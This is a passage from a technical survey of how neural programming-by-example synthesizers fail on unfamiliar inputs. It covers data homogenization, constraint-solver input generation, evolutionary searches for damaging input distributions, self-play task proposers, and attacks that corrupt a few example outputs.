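Shin and colleagues use the term salient variable for any feature of the data whose distribution matters, such as the wall ratio of a grid or the length of a program. Their method, homogenization, makes the training data roughly uniform in the chosen features. Adjusting the generator's settings is not always enough to achieve this, because a program and its inputs must be compatible. For example, discarding every grid on which a program would walk into a wall changes the mix of grids in ways that are hard to predict.

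They therefore add a filter at the end. The generator draws a sample s, and the method keeps it with probability

g(s) = (minₓ P(X = x) + ε) / (P(X = v(s)) + ε)

where v(s) is the sample's value of the salient variable, P(X = x) is the share of samples so far with the value x, and ε is a small constant. The rarest kind of sample always stays, and the commoner a kind is, the more of it the method throws away.

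Suppose 70% of the generator's grids have few markers, 20% have a moderate number and 10% have many. With ε = 0, the method keeps one in seven of the first kind, half of the second and all of the third. Out of 1,000 grids, it keeps about 100 of each kind and discards 700. If one kind is very rare, the method discards nearly every grid. A larger ε makes the method faster but the result less even. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities of keeping each kind become 1/4, 2/3 and 1, so the method keeps about 175, 133 and 100 grids. Shin and colleagues prove that it needs at most 1 + 1/ε draws on average for each sample it keeps, or 11 here.

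They could set most features of the Karel grids directly, so they built the new training set with the same recipe as the varied test set, reusing the original programs. They tested the filter on a simpler problem, predicting the last digit of the result of an expression such as 5+4*(2+3). Networks trained on data from two standard generators scored 78.25% and 83.83% on a mixture of expressions. Evening out the distribution of a single feature, such as expression length or the number of brackets, added between 1 and 7 percentage points.

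The gains on Karel were much larger. The network retrained on varied data scored at least 62.78% on all twelve narrow test sets. Shin and colleagues also trained separate networks on narrow distributions. Each scored between 60% and 70% on its own kind of grid and usually very low on the others. The retrained network did about as well on each kind of grid as the network trained specifically for it. However, all twelve sets lie within the range of grids that the varied training recipe can produce, so the retrained network was not tested on grids outside that range.

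However, accuracy fell on the usual test set. Shin and colleagues call the loss minor, but in Suh and Timen's rerun accuracy dropped from 73.44% to 60.68%. Adding the action-only programs reduced it less, to 71.8%.

### Classroom problems

Neither test set gives much evidence about which model would serve a real user better, so Shin and colleagues collected 36 Karel exercises written by hand for students, from the Hour of Code initiative and an introductory course at Stanford. The original model solved 4 of them and the model trained on varied grids solved 7.

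Many of the exercises need longer programs than the synthetic tasks. They also come with fewer than five examples, often just one, whereas both models had always trained on five. Shin and colleagues retrained both models with a random number of examples between one and five. The original model then solved 12 exercises and the varied model solved 11.

With only 36 problems, a difference of one or even three could easily be chance. The bigger gain came from varying the number of examples, not the walls or markers. The grids in the exercises resembled those in the original training data, so varying the grids could do little to help. Homogenization helps when a user's examples differ from the training data in a feature that the researchers thought to even out. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these features by hand is one of the method's main limitations.

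### Inputs from a constraint solver

Homogenization is harder to apply to DeepCoder's integer lists, because the program determines which inputs are valid. The language treats any number outside a range of roughly −255 to 255 as undefined. If a program computes the running product of a five-number list, for instance, numbers between −3 and 3 are always safe, but larger ones may not be. Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019), in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, compared four ways of generating inputs under this restriction:

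| Method | How it finds inputs | Total score on all four kinds of test data | Example sets that a different program also fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted domain | Works backwards through the program to a range that is always safe, then samples evenly from it | 114.21 | 15% |
| Simple constraints | Asks a constraint solver for any valid inputs that meet a few basic rules | 118.24 | 6% |
| Non-uniform sampling | Samples at random with a preference for small numbers, and discards invalid inputs | 123.14 | 6% |
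| Semantic variation | Asks the solver for inputs that make the program behave in different ways | 126.11 | 4% |

The original DeepCoder method restricts the input domain, which rules out many valid inputs. For example, if a program drops all even numbers before computing the running product, even numbers of any size are harmless, but the method still excludes large ones.

A constraint solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, can find such inputs. Clymo and colleagues translate the program into a formula that relates inputs to outputs, and each solution is an example. One basic rule is that no two examples can share an input or an output. For semantic variation, the system also records whether each line of the program changes the list's length, its first or last element, or its largest or smallest element in each example. Every new example must differ from each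 earlier one in at least one of these respects. The aim is for the examples to show everything the program can do.

They trained a DeepCoder network on data from each method and tested each network on all four kinds of data. A network's score reflects how often it ranked all the functions in the program near the top. The four networks did almost equally well on their own kind of data, and all did worse on unfamiliar data. The two trained on sampled inputs did especially badly on the solver's examples, while the scores of the networks trained on the solver's examples dropped less on sampled ones.

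Semantic variation gave the best total, about 10% above that of the restricted domain. But non-uniform sampling, which needs no solver, came within 3% of that best total and beat the simple use of the solver. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from allowing inputs outside a narrow safe range.

The last column of the table shows how often the examples were ambiguous. In 15% of the example sets from the restricted domain, a different program of the same length as the target or shorter also fit. For example, the largest number was sometimes third in every list, so "take the maximum" and "take the third element" gave the same outputs. Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily less informative than familiar ones, and here the most varied examples were the least ambiguous.

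Clymo and colleagues used another test to try to remove the generators' influence from the comparison. They fixed five inputs, ran many programs on them, and kept only those whose outputs no other program of the same length or shorter could match. Since the inputs were always the same, a network could learn nothing from them alone. All four networks still beat a fixed ranking of the functions by how common they are, so they had learned something about the language beyond the patterns specific to their generators.

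Since DeepCoder's network only guides a search, a poor ranking slows the search. Searches guided by the network trained on data similar to the test set took about a quarter less total time than those guided by the worst network.

A bad training-data generator can hurt performance even more on real data. Clymo and colleagues point out that Parisotto and colleagues' string-editing model solved 97% of synthetic tasks but only 38% of real ones. Training on random data does not always cause such a drop. RobustFill was also trained this way and did well on real spreadsheets.

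### Averages and the worst case

In all these experiments, researchers chose a distribution by hand and measured average accuracy on it. An adversary would choose a particular set of inputs for a particular target. For a target p, let a(p, X) be 1 if the synthesizer succeeds when the example inputs are X, and 0 if it fails. Then for any distribution D over sets that the adversary is allowed to use,

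min_X a(p, X) ≤ average of a(p, X) over X drawn from D

because the lowest value cannot exceed the average. Each measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. For the original Karel model, the bound of 0.04% is already close to the lowest possible. For the retrained model, the lowest figure in the table is 62.78%, which leaves almost everything open. Its accuracy against an adversary could be 60% or zero.

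The gap between average and worst-case accuracy can be large even if the adversary can choose only from kinds of examples already tested. For instance, a model tested on ten target programs with two kinds of grid might solve five programs only with the first kind and the other five only with the second. Its accuracy is 50% on each kind, but an adversary who knows the target program and always picks the worse kind of grid for it reduces accuracy to zero.

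### Newer synthesizers

A close recent counterpart to the Karel experiment comes from symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. This is PBE with formulas as the programs. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, took 144 known formulas, mostly from physics, and gave each synthesizer 255 points per formula. They drew the points from the range of inputs on which the synthesizer had trained, from a smaller region inside that range, or from outside it. The table shows how often some of the synthesizers recovered the exact formula:

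| Synthesizer | Type | Training range | Smaller region inside it | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | Transformer that writes the formula | 31% | 24% | 4% |
| SymFormer | Transformer that writes the formula | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| TPSR | Search guided by a transformer | 35% | 32% | 6% |
| PySR | Search without a trained model | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| Exhaustive search | Search without a trained model | 35% | 35% | 35% |

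The searches without a trained model did as well, or nearly as well, on unfamiliar points as on familiar ones, so the unfamiliar points were still enough to find many of the formulas. TPSR did no better than exhaustive search on familiar points and far worse on unfamiliar ones, which shows that learned guidance can harm a search as well as speed it up. Some of the transformers' low scores came from formulas with more variables than they had trained on. But even on formulas with just two variables, NeSymReS fell from 64% to 18%, and SymFormer from 52% to zero.

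Voigt and colleagues also trained their own transformer in several ways. When the training points were spread evenly over the whole range, the model recovered 35% of the formulas from points of the same kind and none from points in a smaller region inside the range. When the training points came from a mixture of distributions, it recovered 35% and 37% on those two tests, but only 9% from points outside the range. Rescaling all inputs to a standard size first gave 23%, 26% and 23% on the same three tests. This resembles the trade-off in Karel, where greater robustness came with some loss of accuracy on familiar examples. The results also show that "uniform" training data can mean two different things. Drawing every point evenly from the whole range makes all the example sets look much alike, whereas Shin and colleagues varied the character of each grid, so that some were nearly empty and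 others nearly full.

Synthesizers can also fail on unfamiliar programs. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) listed about 7 million arithmetic programs and trained small transformers on different selections of them. Each specification had 1,000 examples, so ambiguity can hardly explain the failures. A model trained on programs with a wide range of behaviours solved 30.5% of new programs selected in the same way, but about 10% of those selected in other ways. A model trained on programs that varied in both behaviour and structure solved about 19%, however the new programs were selected. In a separate test, accuracy did not change when programs behaved in ways outside the training data, but it fell from 18.8% to 13.0% when their structure was new. Larger models did better overall but did not close that gap.

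Search can recover much of the lost accuracy. Ouellette (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain*, trained a network on 14 simple grid transformations, such as flipping a picture or shifting it to the right, and tested it on seven new ones that combined the same operations differently. The network solved 10% of the tasks when it used its most probable instruction at each step, and 80% when it guided a search with a three-minute limit. Macfarlane and Bonnet (2024), in *Searching Latent Program Spaces*, doubled accuracy on unfamiliar tasks by adding a search through lists of numbers that represent programs, rather than through program text. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), all the models were nearly perfect on familiar tasks, but the ones without a search failed on unfamiliar ones.

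## Automatic search for distributions that defeat a synthesizer

A synthesizer can do well on every unfamiliar test set that researchers pick by hand and still fail on a kind of input nobody thought to try. Suh and Timen therefore built a method that automatically searches for a distribution of inputs on which a trained synthesizer solves as few problems as possible. They used the distributions it found both to test synthesizers and to retrain them.

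### How the search works

Most of the experiments use PCCoder, which predicts programs over integer lists one statement at a time. Four numbers define each distribution: the smallest and largest integers allowed, and the shortest and longest list lengths. The generator picks a length uniformly at random within the length limits, then fills the list with integers picked the same way within the integer limits. With integers from −256 to 255 and lists of 1 to 20 items, there are about 28 million such distributions.

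The search is evolutionary, which means that it repeatedly keeps the most damaging distributions and makes altered copies of them:

1. Create n random distributions. The integer limits start near zero, because more programs can run on small inputs.
2. For each distribution, generate 100 random programs of five statements, draw inputs for them, and run them to get the outputs.
3. Give PCCoder 60 seconds on each problem. The distribution's fitness is the share of problems for which PCCoder does not return a program that fits the examples.
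4. Keep the m distributions with the highest fitness, and make n/m − 1 altered copies of each by adding random amounts to the four limits.
5. Return to step 2 with the new set of distributions.

Here is one generation with invented numbers, using four distributions, two survivors and ten problems each:

| Distribution | Integers | List lengths | Failures out of 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
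| A | −8 to 12 | 3 to 6 | 2 | Dropped |
| B | −3 to 5 | 10 to 15 | 6 | Kept |
| C | 1 to 9 | 2 to 4 | 4 | Kept |
| D | −20 to 15 | 8 to 18 | 1 | Dropped |

B and C survive with fitness 0.6 and 0.4, and each gets one altered copy. If the random amounts for B are −9, +20, +4 and +3, its copy has integers from −12 to 25 and lists of 14 to 18 items. If those for C are +3, +21, +3 and +6, its copy has integers from 4 to 30 and lists of 5 to 10 items. The next generation consists of B, C and the two copies, all evaluated on new problems.

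In the real search, the first round can change an integer limit by as much as 250. This maximum change halves each round and is about 8 by the sixth. A distribution that defeats PCCoder on every problem takes 100 minutes to score, so the search uses short programs and a short time limit.

To retrain PCCoder, Suh and Timen put this search inside a larger loop. They began with a model trained on 140,000 problems from the standard generator. They ran the search against it, added problems from the worst distribution to the training data, and trained the model again. They repeated this 20 times, adding 160,000 problems in total. Each search ran against the latest version of the model, so a weakness that training had already fixed would no longer score highly.

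### Results on integer lists

They compared this model with three others, each trained on 300,000 problems from a different generator. The first, the standard generator, restricts inputs to a range that is always safe for the program. The second applies Shin and colleagues' homogenization to the same four limits. The third uses Clymo and colleagues' non-uniform sampling, which favours small numbers.

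Suh and Timen also made two test sets by hand. They noticed that the few human-written examples in the DeepCoder and PCCoder papers mostly use small positive numbers, so one set allows only integers from 1 to 10. The other allows 1 to 10 for single integers and 1 to 255 inside lists. The table shows how many problems each model solved when the target programs had five statements.

| Test set | Standard model | Homogenized | Non-uniform | Adversarial |
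|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard generator | 94.6% | 95.4% | 51.8% | 94.0% |
| Homogenized | 95.8% | 97.6% | 49.8% | 94.0% |
| Non-uniform sampling | 18.8% | 21.8% | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| Integers from 1 to 10 | 60.4% | 62.0% | 44.0% | 70.0% |
| Small integers | 60.2% | 60.2% | 55.8% | 75.4% |

The standard model solved 94.6% of problems on data like its training data, but only 18.8% of the non-uniform set. The adversarially trained model did almost as well as the standard model on the standard set and had no comparable drop on any set. It also did best on both hand-made sets, which are outside the search space. It kept its advantage on longer target programs, although the search had scored distributions only on five-statement programs. With 14 statements, it solved 26.8% of the non-uniform set, compared with 8.4% for the standard model.

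Suh and Timen then ran the search once more against each finished model:

| Model | Integers in the worst distribution found | List lengths | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −43 to 58 | 16 to 19 | 6% |
| Homogenized | −6 to 5 | 10 to 20 | 9% |
| Non-uniform | 2 to 55 | 18 to 20 | 51% |
| Adversarial | 2 to 12 | 4 to 17 | 81% |

The lowest score the search found for the non-uniform model was well above the lowest scores it found for the standard and homogenized models. This changes the ranking from the first table, where the non-uniform model looks like the weakest of the four because it loses on every test set except its own.

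The search also missed worse distributions. The non-uniform model scored 51% on its searched set but 44% on the hand-made set of integers from 1 to 10, and the adversarial model scored 81% on its searched set but 70% on the hand-made one. Each searched set has only 100 problems, so the seven-point gap could be chance, but the eleven-point gap probably isn't. Suh and Timen attribute the misses mainly to the 1-to-10 set being outside the space they searched. Based on the lowest score for each model in either table, the four models solve at most 6%, 9%, 44% and 70% of problems in their worst cases, and searching a richer family of distributions might lower any of these figures.

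The researcher still has to choose that family. Suh and Timen argue that this is easier than choosing which features to even out, because the rule is to take the largest family the search can handle. That is fair, but the four limits don't control whether numbers repeat, lists are sorted or the five examples are nearly identical, so the search can discover a weakness to any of these only by accident.

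Two comparisons are missing. The first is with a random search over the same number of distributions, which might do nearly as well when there are only four numbers to choose. The second is with a model trained on twenty randomly chosen distributions, which is needed to tell how much of the improvement came from attacking the model and how much from more varied training data.

### Overfitting, ambiguity or harder problems

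A low score could mean that the model has overfitted, learning patterns that work only on its training data. It could also mean that the examples are ambiguous or that the problems are harder for any synthesizer.

Suh and Timen rule out ambiguity because PCCoder gets credit for any program that fits the examples. If every number in the examples is zero, the model has little chance of returning the program that generated them, but the problem is still easy because a great many programs fit. This argument holds for the integer-list experiments. The scoring rule also means that a solution always exists, since the target program itself fits.

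If ambiguity makes problems easier, a search for low scores will tend to favour informative examples, which rule out more programs and so make problems harder. The standard generator's examples were the most ambiguous of the four kinds that Clymo and colleagues compared, so some of the standard model's 94.6% may come from problems that ambiguity made easier.

That can't explain a fall to 18.8%, because the non-uniform model solved 97.4% of the same problems. The two models have the same design and time limit and differ only in their training data. By the earlier test, this is about as clear a case of brittleness as any in the literature.

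The searched sets have no such control. Each model was tested only on the set found for it, so it is unknown how the adversarial model would do on the distribution that reduced the standard model to 6%. Given its scores elsewhere, it would probably do far better. If so, overfitting would be the main cause there too.

Small positive integers seem to be harder for every model. None solved more than 70% of the 1-to-10 set, and Suh and Timen suggest that even a person might struggle to tell programs apart using such examples. Small inputs are also valid for more programs, so the mix of target programs may change along with the inputs. If people prefer small positive numbers, as the handful of published examples suggests, ordinary users may supply some of the harder specifications even without an adversary.

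### The same search on Karel

For Karel, the four numbers are the height and width of the grid, the chance that a cell contains a wall, and the chance that a cell without a wall contains markers. Two rounds of mutation were enough.

| Test set | Original model | Homogenized | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test set | 73.44% | 60.68% | 62.60% |
| Average of the twelve narrow sets | 29.61% | 62.46% | 62.53% |
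| Set searched out against each model | 21.51% | 58.97% | 58.22% |

Both repairs roughly doubled accuracy on the narrow sets, and the search had no real advantage over homogenization, probably because Karel grids are easy to even out directly. Homogenization removed more than 90% of the unevenness in walls and markers, measured as distance from a uniform distribution, but only about 11% in the integer lists, where the program limits which inputs are valid. Automatic search seems most useful when researchers can't control the inputs directly.

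The Karel results also extend the findings of Shin and colleagues. Most of the twelve narrow sets lie outside the space of the evolutionary search, because the search always makes piles of one to nine markers equally likely. The adversarial model still scored between 57% and 72% on all twelve.

Ambiguity is harder to rule out as a cause of failure in Karel, because the usual score also requires a correct result on a held-out grid, where a program that fits the examples can still fail. But the repaired models solved twice as many problems on the same twelve sets, so ambiguity cannot account for most of the original model's failures.

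Nobody has explained why the original model's average of 29.61% is nearly three times the 10.68% that Shin and colleagues measured. Suh and Timen rebuilt the test sets with different numbers of grids, different grid sizes and different limits on how often to retry a program, and the average stayed near 30%. They suspect that the earlier network trained badly. If so, the usual test set did not reveal it, because that network scored 73.52% on it and theirs scored 73.44%.

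The rebuilt test sets may also differ from the originals. When Shin and colleagues built their varied set, they rejected grids on which the target program crashed, and the procedure for the rebuilt sets has no such step. But a simple difference in difficulty would not explain the results, because the rebuilt sets were easier for the unrepaired model and harder for the homogenized one, which averaged about 70% on the original sets and 62% on the rebuilt ones. The broad conclusion holds either way, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain by a factor of three.

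### From distributions to single specifications

An evolutionary search of this kind lowers an average. The adversary fixes four numbers, and chance then picks the programs and the inputs. A stronger adversary would take one target program and choose the exact inputs that make the synthesizer fail on it. With a(p, X) again standing for success (1) or failure (0) on target p with example inputs X, the two adversaries reduce accuracy to

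distribution search: min over D of the average of a(p, X), with p random and X drawn from D

single-specification search: average over p of min over X in A(p) of a(p, X)

where A(p) is the collection of input sets that the adversary may use for p. If A(p) includes everything the distributions can produce, the second figure can never be higher than the first. It could be much lower, because five lists of 20 items give the adversary 100 integers to choose separately for each target.

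The adversarial model solved 81 of 100 sampled problems using randomly drawn inputs. An attacker would search for other valid inputs to those 81 programs on which the model fails. If such inputs existed for half of the programs, accuracy against this attacker would be about 40%. The simplest attack would draw a thousand input sets for each program, run the synthesizer on all of them, and keep any on which it fails. Each success would provide a matched pair of correct example sets for the same program, one that the synthesizer solves and one that it doesn't.

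No published study appears to have carried out this attack on a learned synthesizer, though several come close. Si and Zhang search individual specifications, but they corrupt the examples, and their synthesizer is hand-designed, with a language kept small enough that they could search exhaustively for attacks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation* (2021) tests program synthesizers on about 1,000 adversarial problems, but changes the wording of a text description instead of any examples. *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a search for true inputs on which a returned program is wrong, but this detects an error after synthesis rather than causing one by attacking the specification.

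Methods for choosing individual true examples exist, but they were built to help the synthesizer. Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, trained one model to pick examples and another to infer the program from them. Their programs are regular expressions, which are patterns that a text either matches or does not. Suppose the target is `a+b*`, meaning one or more a's followed by any number of b's. The text "ab" matches it, but also matches the rival `a*b+c?`, which requires at least one b. "aa" is a better example because it matches only the target.

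Their system automates this choice. The first model generates possible examples, the second generates programs that the examples so far might specify, and the system checks which programs fit which examples. It then adds the example that makes the target program most likely, and repeats. In a trial with 11 people, a synthesizer trained on such examples identified the intended pattern 22.8 percentage points more often than one trained on random examples.

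This system could easily be turned against the synthesizer by having it pick "ab" and then add true examples that eliminate as few rival programs as possible, but this would only produce ambiguous specifications, which defeat any synthesizer. An attack that reveals brittleness has to find examples that rule out the rival programs and still make the model fail, so it would need to score each candidate set on both criteria.

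### Models trained to propose difficult examples

Suh and Timen suggested replacing their evolutionary search with a neural network trained to generate problems that a given synthesizer cannot solve. Systems like this began to appear in 2025, mostly to produce training data for language models.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to both propose and solve programming tasks. One of the three kinds of task is programming by example. As proposer, the model takes a Python program from a store of earlier ones and writes new inputs for it and a short message describing it. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the outputs, so every example is correct. As solver, the model receives the message and half of the examples, and must write a program that is also correct on the hidden half.

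If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1

A task scores 0.875 if the solver succeeds on one of eight attempts, 0.125 if it succeeds on seven, and 0 if it never succeeds.

This is surprisingly close to the missing attack. The target program is fixed, and the proposer chooses only the inputs and the message, earning more for harder choices. But the proposer earns nothing if the solver always fails. That makes sense for training, because a solver learns nothing from a task it never solves, and such a task may be impossible. However, the specifications a solver never gets right are the interesting ones for testing robustness.

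The reward also cannot distinguish tasks that are hard because the solver is brittle from tasks that are hard because they are ambiguous. A proposer can make a task difficult by finding odd but informative inputs, or by showing uninformative ones and writing a vague message. Zhao and colleagues included the message because infinitely many programs fit any set of examples, but they placed no constraints on its content. They measured the benefits on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks, which do not show whether the solver became more robust to unusual examples.

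Those benefits were small. Training the model to propose tasks as well as solve them raised its overall average from 45.4% to 46.8%. When *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with a different base model, the difficulty reward raised coding accuracy from 55.0% to 56.9% but made little difference in mathematics, with 47.7% against 48.0%. The solver-only figures come from a single run. *CompassPlay* suggests that equally hard tasks can differ in how much they teach. It instead rewards a task if training on it would change the solver's parameters in a similar direction to training on 32 reference problems. With this reward, accuracy reached 58.4% in coding and 50.4% in mathematics.

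Proposers can also go wrong during long training. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much reusable structure a model could learn from each of the three kinds of task in *Absolute Zero*. Programming by example offered the most, but the amount fluctuated during training instead of growing. They also describe proposers in several systems drifting towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. According to *Skill Self-Play* (2026), rewarding medium difficulty often leads to ill-posed tasks that only look difficult, so its method adds a filter to keep sound ones.

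*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in theorem proving. The proposer learned to write long, convoluted statements, and eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "this or that". A second model that scored each problem for relevance and clarity prevented this. Computing outputs by running a program rules out contradictory examples, but a proposer can still choose a needlessly convoluted program or uninformative inputs.

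In all these systems the solver learns along with the proposer or from its tasks, but an attack needs a fixed solver. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a model to write Python functions, inputs and hints for a fixed language model to solve from five examples. They aimed for tasks that the solver gets right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every candidate would take a lot of compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict from a language model's internal activations whether a task would fall in that range. They used its prediction as the reward for the task-writing model.

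Measured by real attempts, the share of tasks in the range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion parameters, and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. The task writer also began to repeat one topic. Training it against the most pessimistic of several classifiers reduced the repetition and kept most of the gain.

However, the writer could choose a difficult function as well as difficult inputs, so these tasks may be hard for any synthesizer. Keeping the function fixed and comparing the proposed inputs with ordinary ones would test brittleness directly.

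One adversary of this kind comes from mathematical optimization. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to write individual problems for a fixed conventional solver and rewards it according to how much searching the solver has to do. Because the solver proves its answers optimal, a difficult problem makes it take longer. A learned synthesizer facing such an adversary could also run out of time, or it could return a program that fits every example but is wrong on the next input.

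## Corrupting a few examples in a specification

The searches in the previous section all kept the example outputs correct. Si and Zhang study an adversary who can supply incorrect ones. Their main synthesizer is symbolic, with no trained component, and they tested learned synthesizers only in a small trial with prompted language models. They measured how much damage a few incorrect examples can do to a synthesizer that searches its whole language and makes no search errors of its own.

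Their synthesizer searches for programs that edit short texts. Programs in its DSL pick out words or runs of digits and add or remove text at either end. The version of the DSL used for public benchmarks contains 379,910 programs. A program's loss is the number of examples it gets wrong, and the synthesizer returns the program with the lowest loss. It breaks ties by choosing the program with the lowest complexity score, then by a fixed rule.

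### How many edits a rival needs

The number of edits an adversary needs depends on the disagreement margin, m, which is the number of given examples on which the target program and a rival program produce different outputs. For example, if the target cuts each name at the first space and the rival cuts it at the last, m is the number of three-part names in the specification. Two-part names don't affect m because both programs produce the same output for them.

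With a margin of 1, only "Mary Ann Evans → Mary" separates the two programs. The adversary changes that output to "Mary Ann". The target now fails one example and the rival fits them all, so the synthesizer selects the rival. The examples show no sign of tampering, because a user who wanted the rival would have typed the same ones.

Adding "John Stuart Mill → John" raises the margin to 2. If the adversary changes one of the two outputs, each program gets one example wrong, and the synthesizer returns whichever program it ranks higher. If the adversary changes both, the rival program fits every example.

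Adding "Edgar Allan Poe → Edgar" makes the margin 3. After one edit, the target now has one error and the rival has two, but a second edit reverses those counts. Each cell in the table gives the target's loss, then the rival's.

| Margin | No edits | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 (rival wins) | – | – |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 (tie) | 2, 0 (rival wins) | – |
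| 3 | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 (rival wins) | 3, 0 (rival wins) |
| 5 | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 (rival wins) |

If the adversary changes the outputs of k of the m separating examples to the rival's, the target has loss k and the rival has loss m − k. The rival wins if m < 2k. If m = 2k, they tie, and the rival wins only if the cost or the tie-breaking rule favours it. No other choice of outputs does better, because each edit adds at most one to the target's loss and takes at most one from the rival's. The target is therefore safe from k edits if its margin over every rival is more than 2k. With many rivals, the one with the smallest margin is usually the most dangerous.

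This is the same threshold as in the general ambiguity bound, so a synthesizer that minimizes loss protects its users about as well as any deterministic synthesizer could if it had to serve all targets equally. Every successful attack on outputs in Si and Zhang's study was therefore on a specification with a margin of 2k or less, where no synthesizer could have protected both possible targets. None of these failures counts as brittleness by the earlier test, so the experiments measure how often example sets leave too little margin.

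A learned synthesizer is subject to the same bound, but it is not guaranteed to withstand the attacks that a loss minimizer withstands. One strange output might make it fail even when the other examples all clearly identify the target.

Many synthesizers don't minimize loss at all and accept only programs that fit every example. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use such a rule. Their system starts with a language model's estimate of how likely each program is, then asks the user for the outputs on well-chosen inputs. After each answer, the probability of a program f becomes

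p(f | D) ∝ p⁰(f) · ∏ 1{f(x) = y}

where p⁰(f) is the initial estimate, D is the set of examples so far, and the product runs over the pairs (x, y) in D. Each factor is 1 if the program gets that example right and 0 if it doesn't. One mistake therefore reduces a program's probability to zero. Chan and Cotterell assume that the answers are true. If one were false, it would eliminate the target permanently, whatever its margin and however many true answers followed.

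Under a strict rule, the effect of a false row depends on which other programs the language contains. With a margin of 3 and one false row, neither the target nor the rival fits every row, so the synthesizer returns a third program that does, or nothing if none exists. Returning nothing at least alerts the user. A loss minimizer would have returned the target despite the false row.

With a loss minimizer, the user can also get a warning by checking whether the returned program reproduces every row. After two edits at margin 3, the minimizer returns the rival program, which still gets one unedited row wrong. To avoid this mismatch, an adversary must rewrite all m separating rows, which takes more edits than getting the rival returned.

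### Searching for the most damaging edits

An adversary could replace an output with any text at all, which leaves infinitely many edits to consider. Si and Zhang make the search finite by restricting the replacements:

1. For each example, collect replacement outputs that programs in the language could produce. These form the candidate pool.
2. Build altered specifications by changing up to k outputs to ones from the pool.
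3. Run the synthesizer on each altered specification and test the program it returns on held-out inputs.
4. Keep the altered specification that does the most damage.

Restricting the pool in this way loses little, because a false output helps a rival only if the rival produces it.

Attacks on the training data of classifiers pose a similar problem. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes an attacker who may flip p training labels and wants to maximize the resulting classifier's error. Each choice of labels leads to a different trained model, so the attack uses a heuristic instead of trying every combination. Exhaustive search is more practical in PBE because there are only a few examples and synthesis replaces training.

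Si and Zhang compare three ways to search for an attack. Exact search tries every combination of edits in the pool. Greedy search makes the most damaging single edit, then adds the best second edit. Beam search keeps the 32 most promising partial attacks at each step. They ran all three on sets of 30 generated tasks. Each task had one target and one main rival, which differed on a chosen number of examples.

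| Margin | Examples | Budget | Altered specifications | Exact search | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 153 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 210 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 30 of 30 |

Exact search succeeded in all the cases where the margin and budget made success possible, and in no others. With a margin of 2 and a budget of 1, the best an attack can do is force a tie, and the zero in the table means that the target won every tie.

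Greedy search found no attacks at budget 2, although one existed for each of the 60 tasks. It failed because the right first edit doesn't change held-out accuracy. That edit produces a tie when the margin is 2 and leaves the target one error ahead when the margin is 3, so the synthesizer still returns the target. The right edit therefore looks no better than a useless one, such as changing a row on which the target and the rival agree. Si and Zhang call this a plateau. If greedy search makes a useless edit first, its one remaining edit isn't enough.

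Greedy search works well when every edit makes measurable progress. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many training labels an attacker must flip to change a classifier's prediction. For very wide networks trained with a regression loss, each label contributes separately to the score behind the prediction, so flipping the most influential labels first gives the smallest successful attack.

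Each edit to a specification also contributes independently to the losses, though not to the accuracy. An edit that copies the rival program's output narrows the gap between the two losses by 2, even if the returned program stays the same. A greedy search that scored edits by this gap would probably have got past the plateau. The search seems to have failed because of how it measured progress, and Si and Zhang are right to treat a failed greedy attack as weak evidence of robustness.

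Beam search's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because these tasks allow so few edits. The tasks with a margin of 2 have six examples with three possible replacements each, which makes 18 single edits and 135 double edits (15 pairs of examples times nine combinations of replacements). The tasks with a margin of 3 have 21 single edits. A beam of 32 holds all the single edits in both cases, so the search discarded none of them and went on to try every pair. These results don't show whether it would do as well with hundreds of single edits, nearly all of which look harmless.

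### Chosen edits and random ones

To test whether choosing the edit carefully matters, Si and Zhang compared the best single edit with three kinds of random change: an ordinary typo, a replacement of an output with a random one from the same candidate pool, and a random replacement that alters the text about as much as the best edit did. They ran 200 trials of each kind on every task.

| Tasks | Number | Best single edit | Typos | Random output from the pool | Random change of similar size |
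|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked for fragility | 8 | 100% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Margin 1, five examples | 30 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Margin 2, six examples | 30 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Margin 3, seven examples | 30 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
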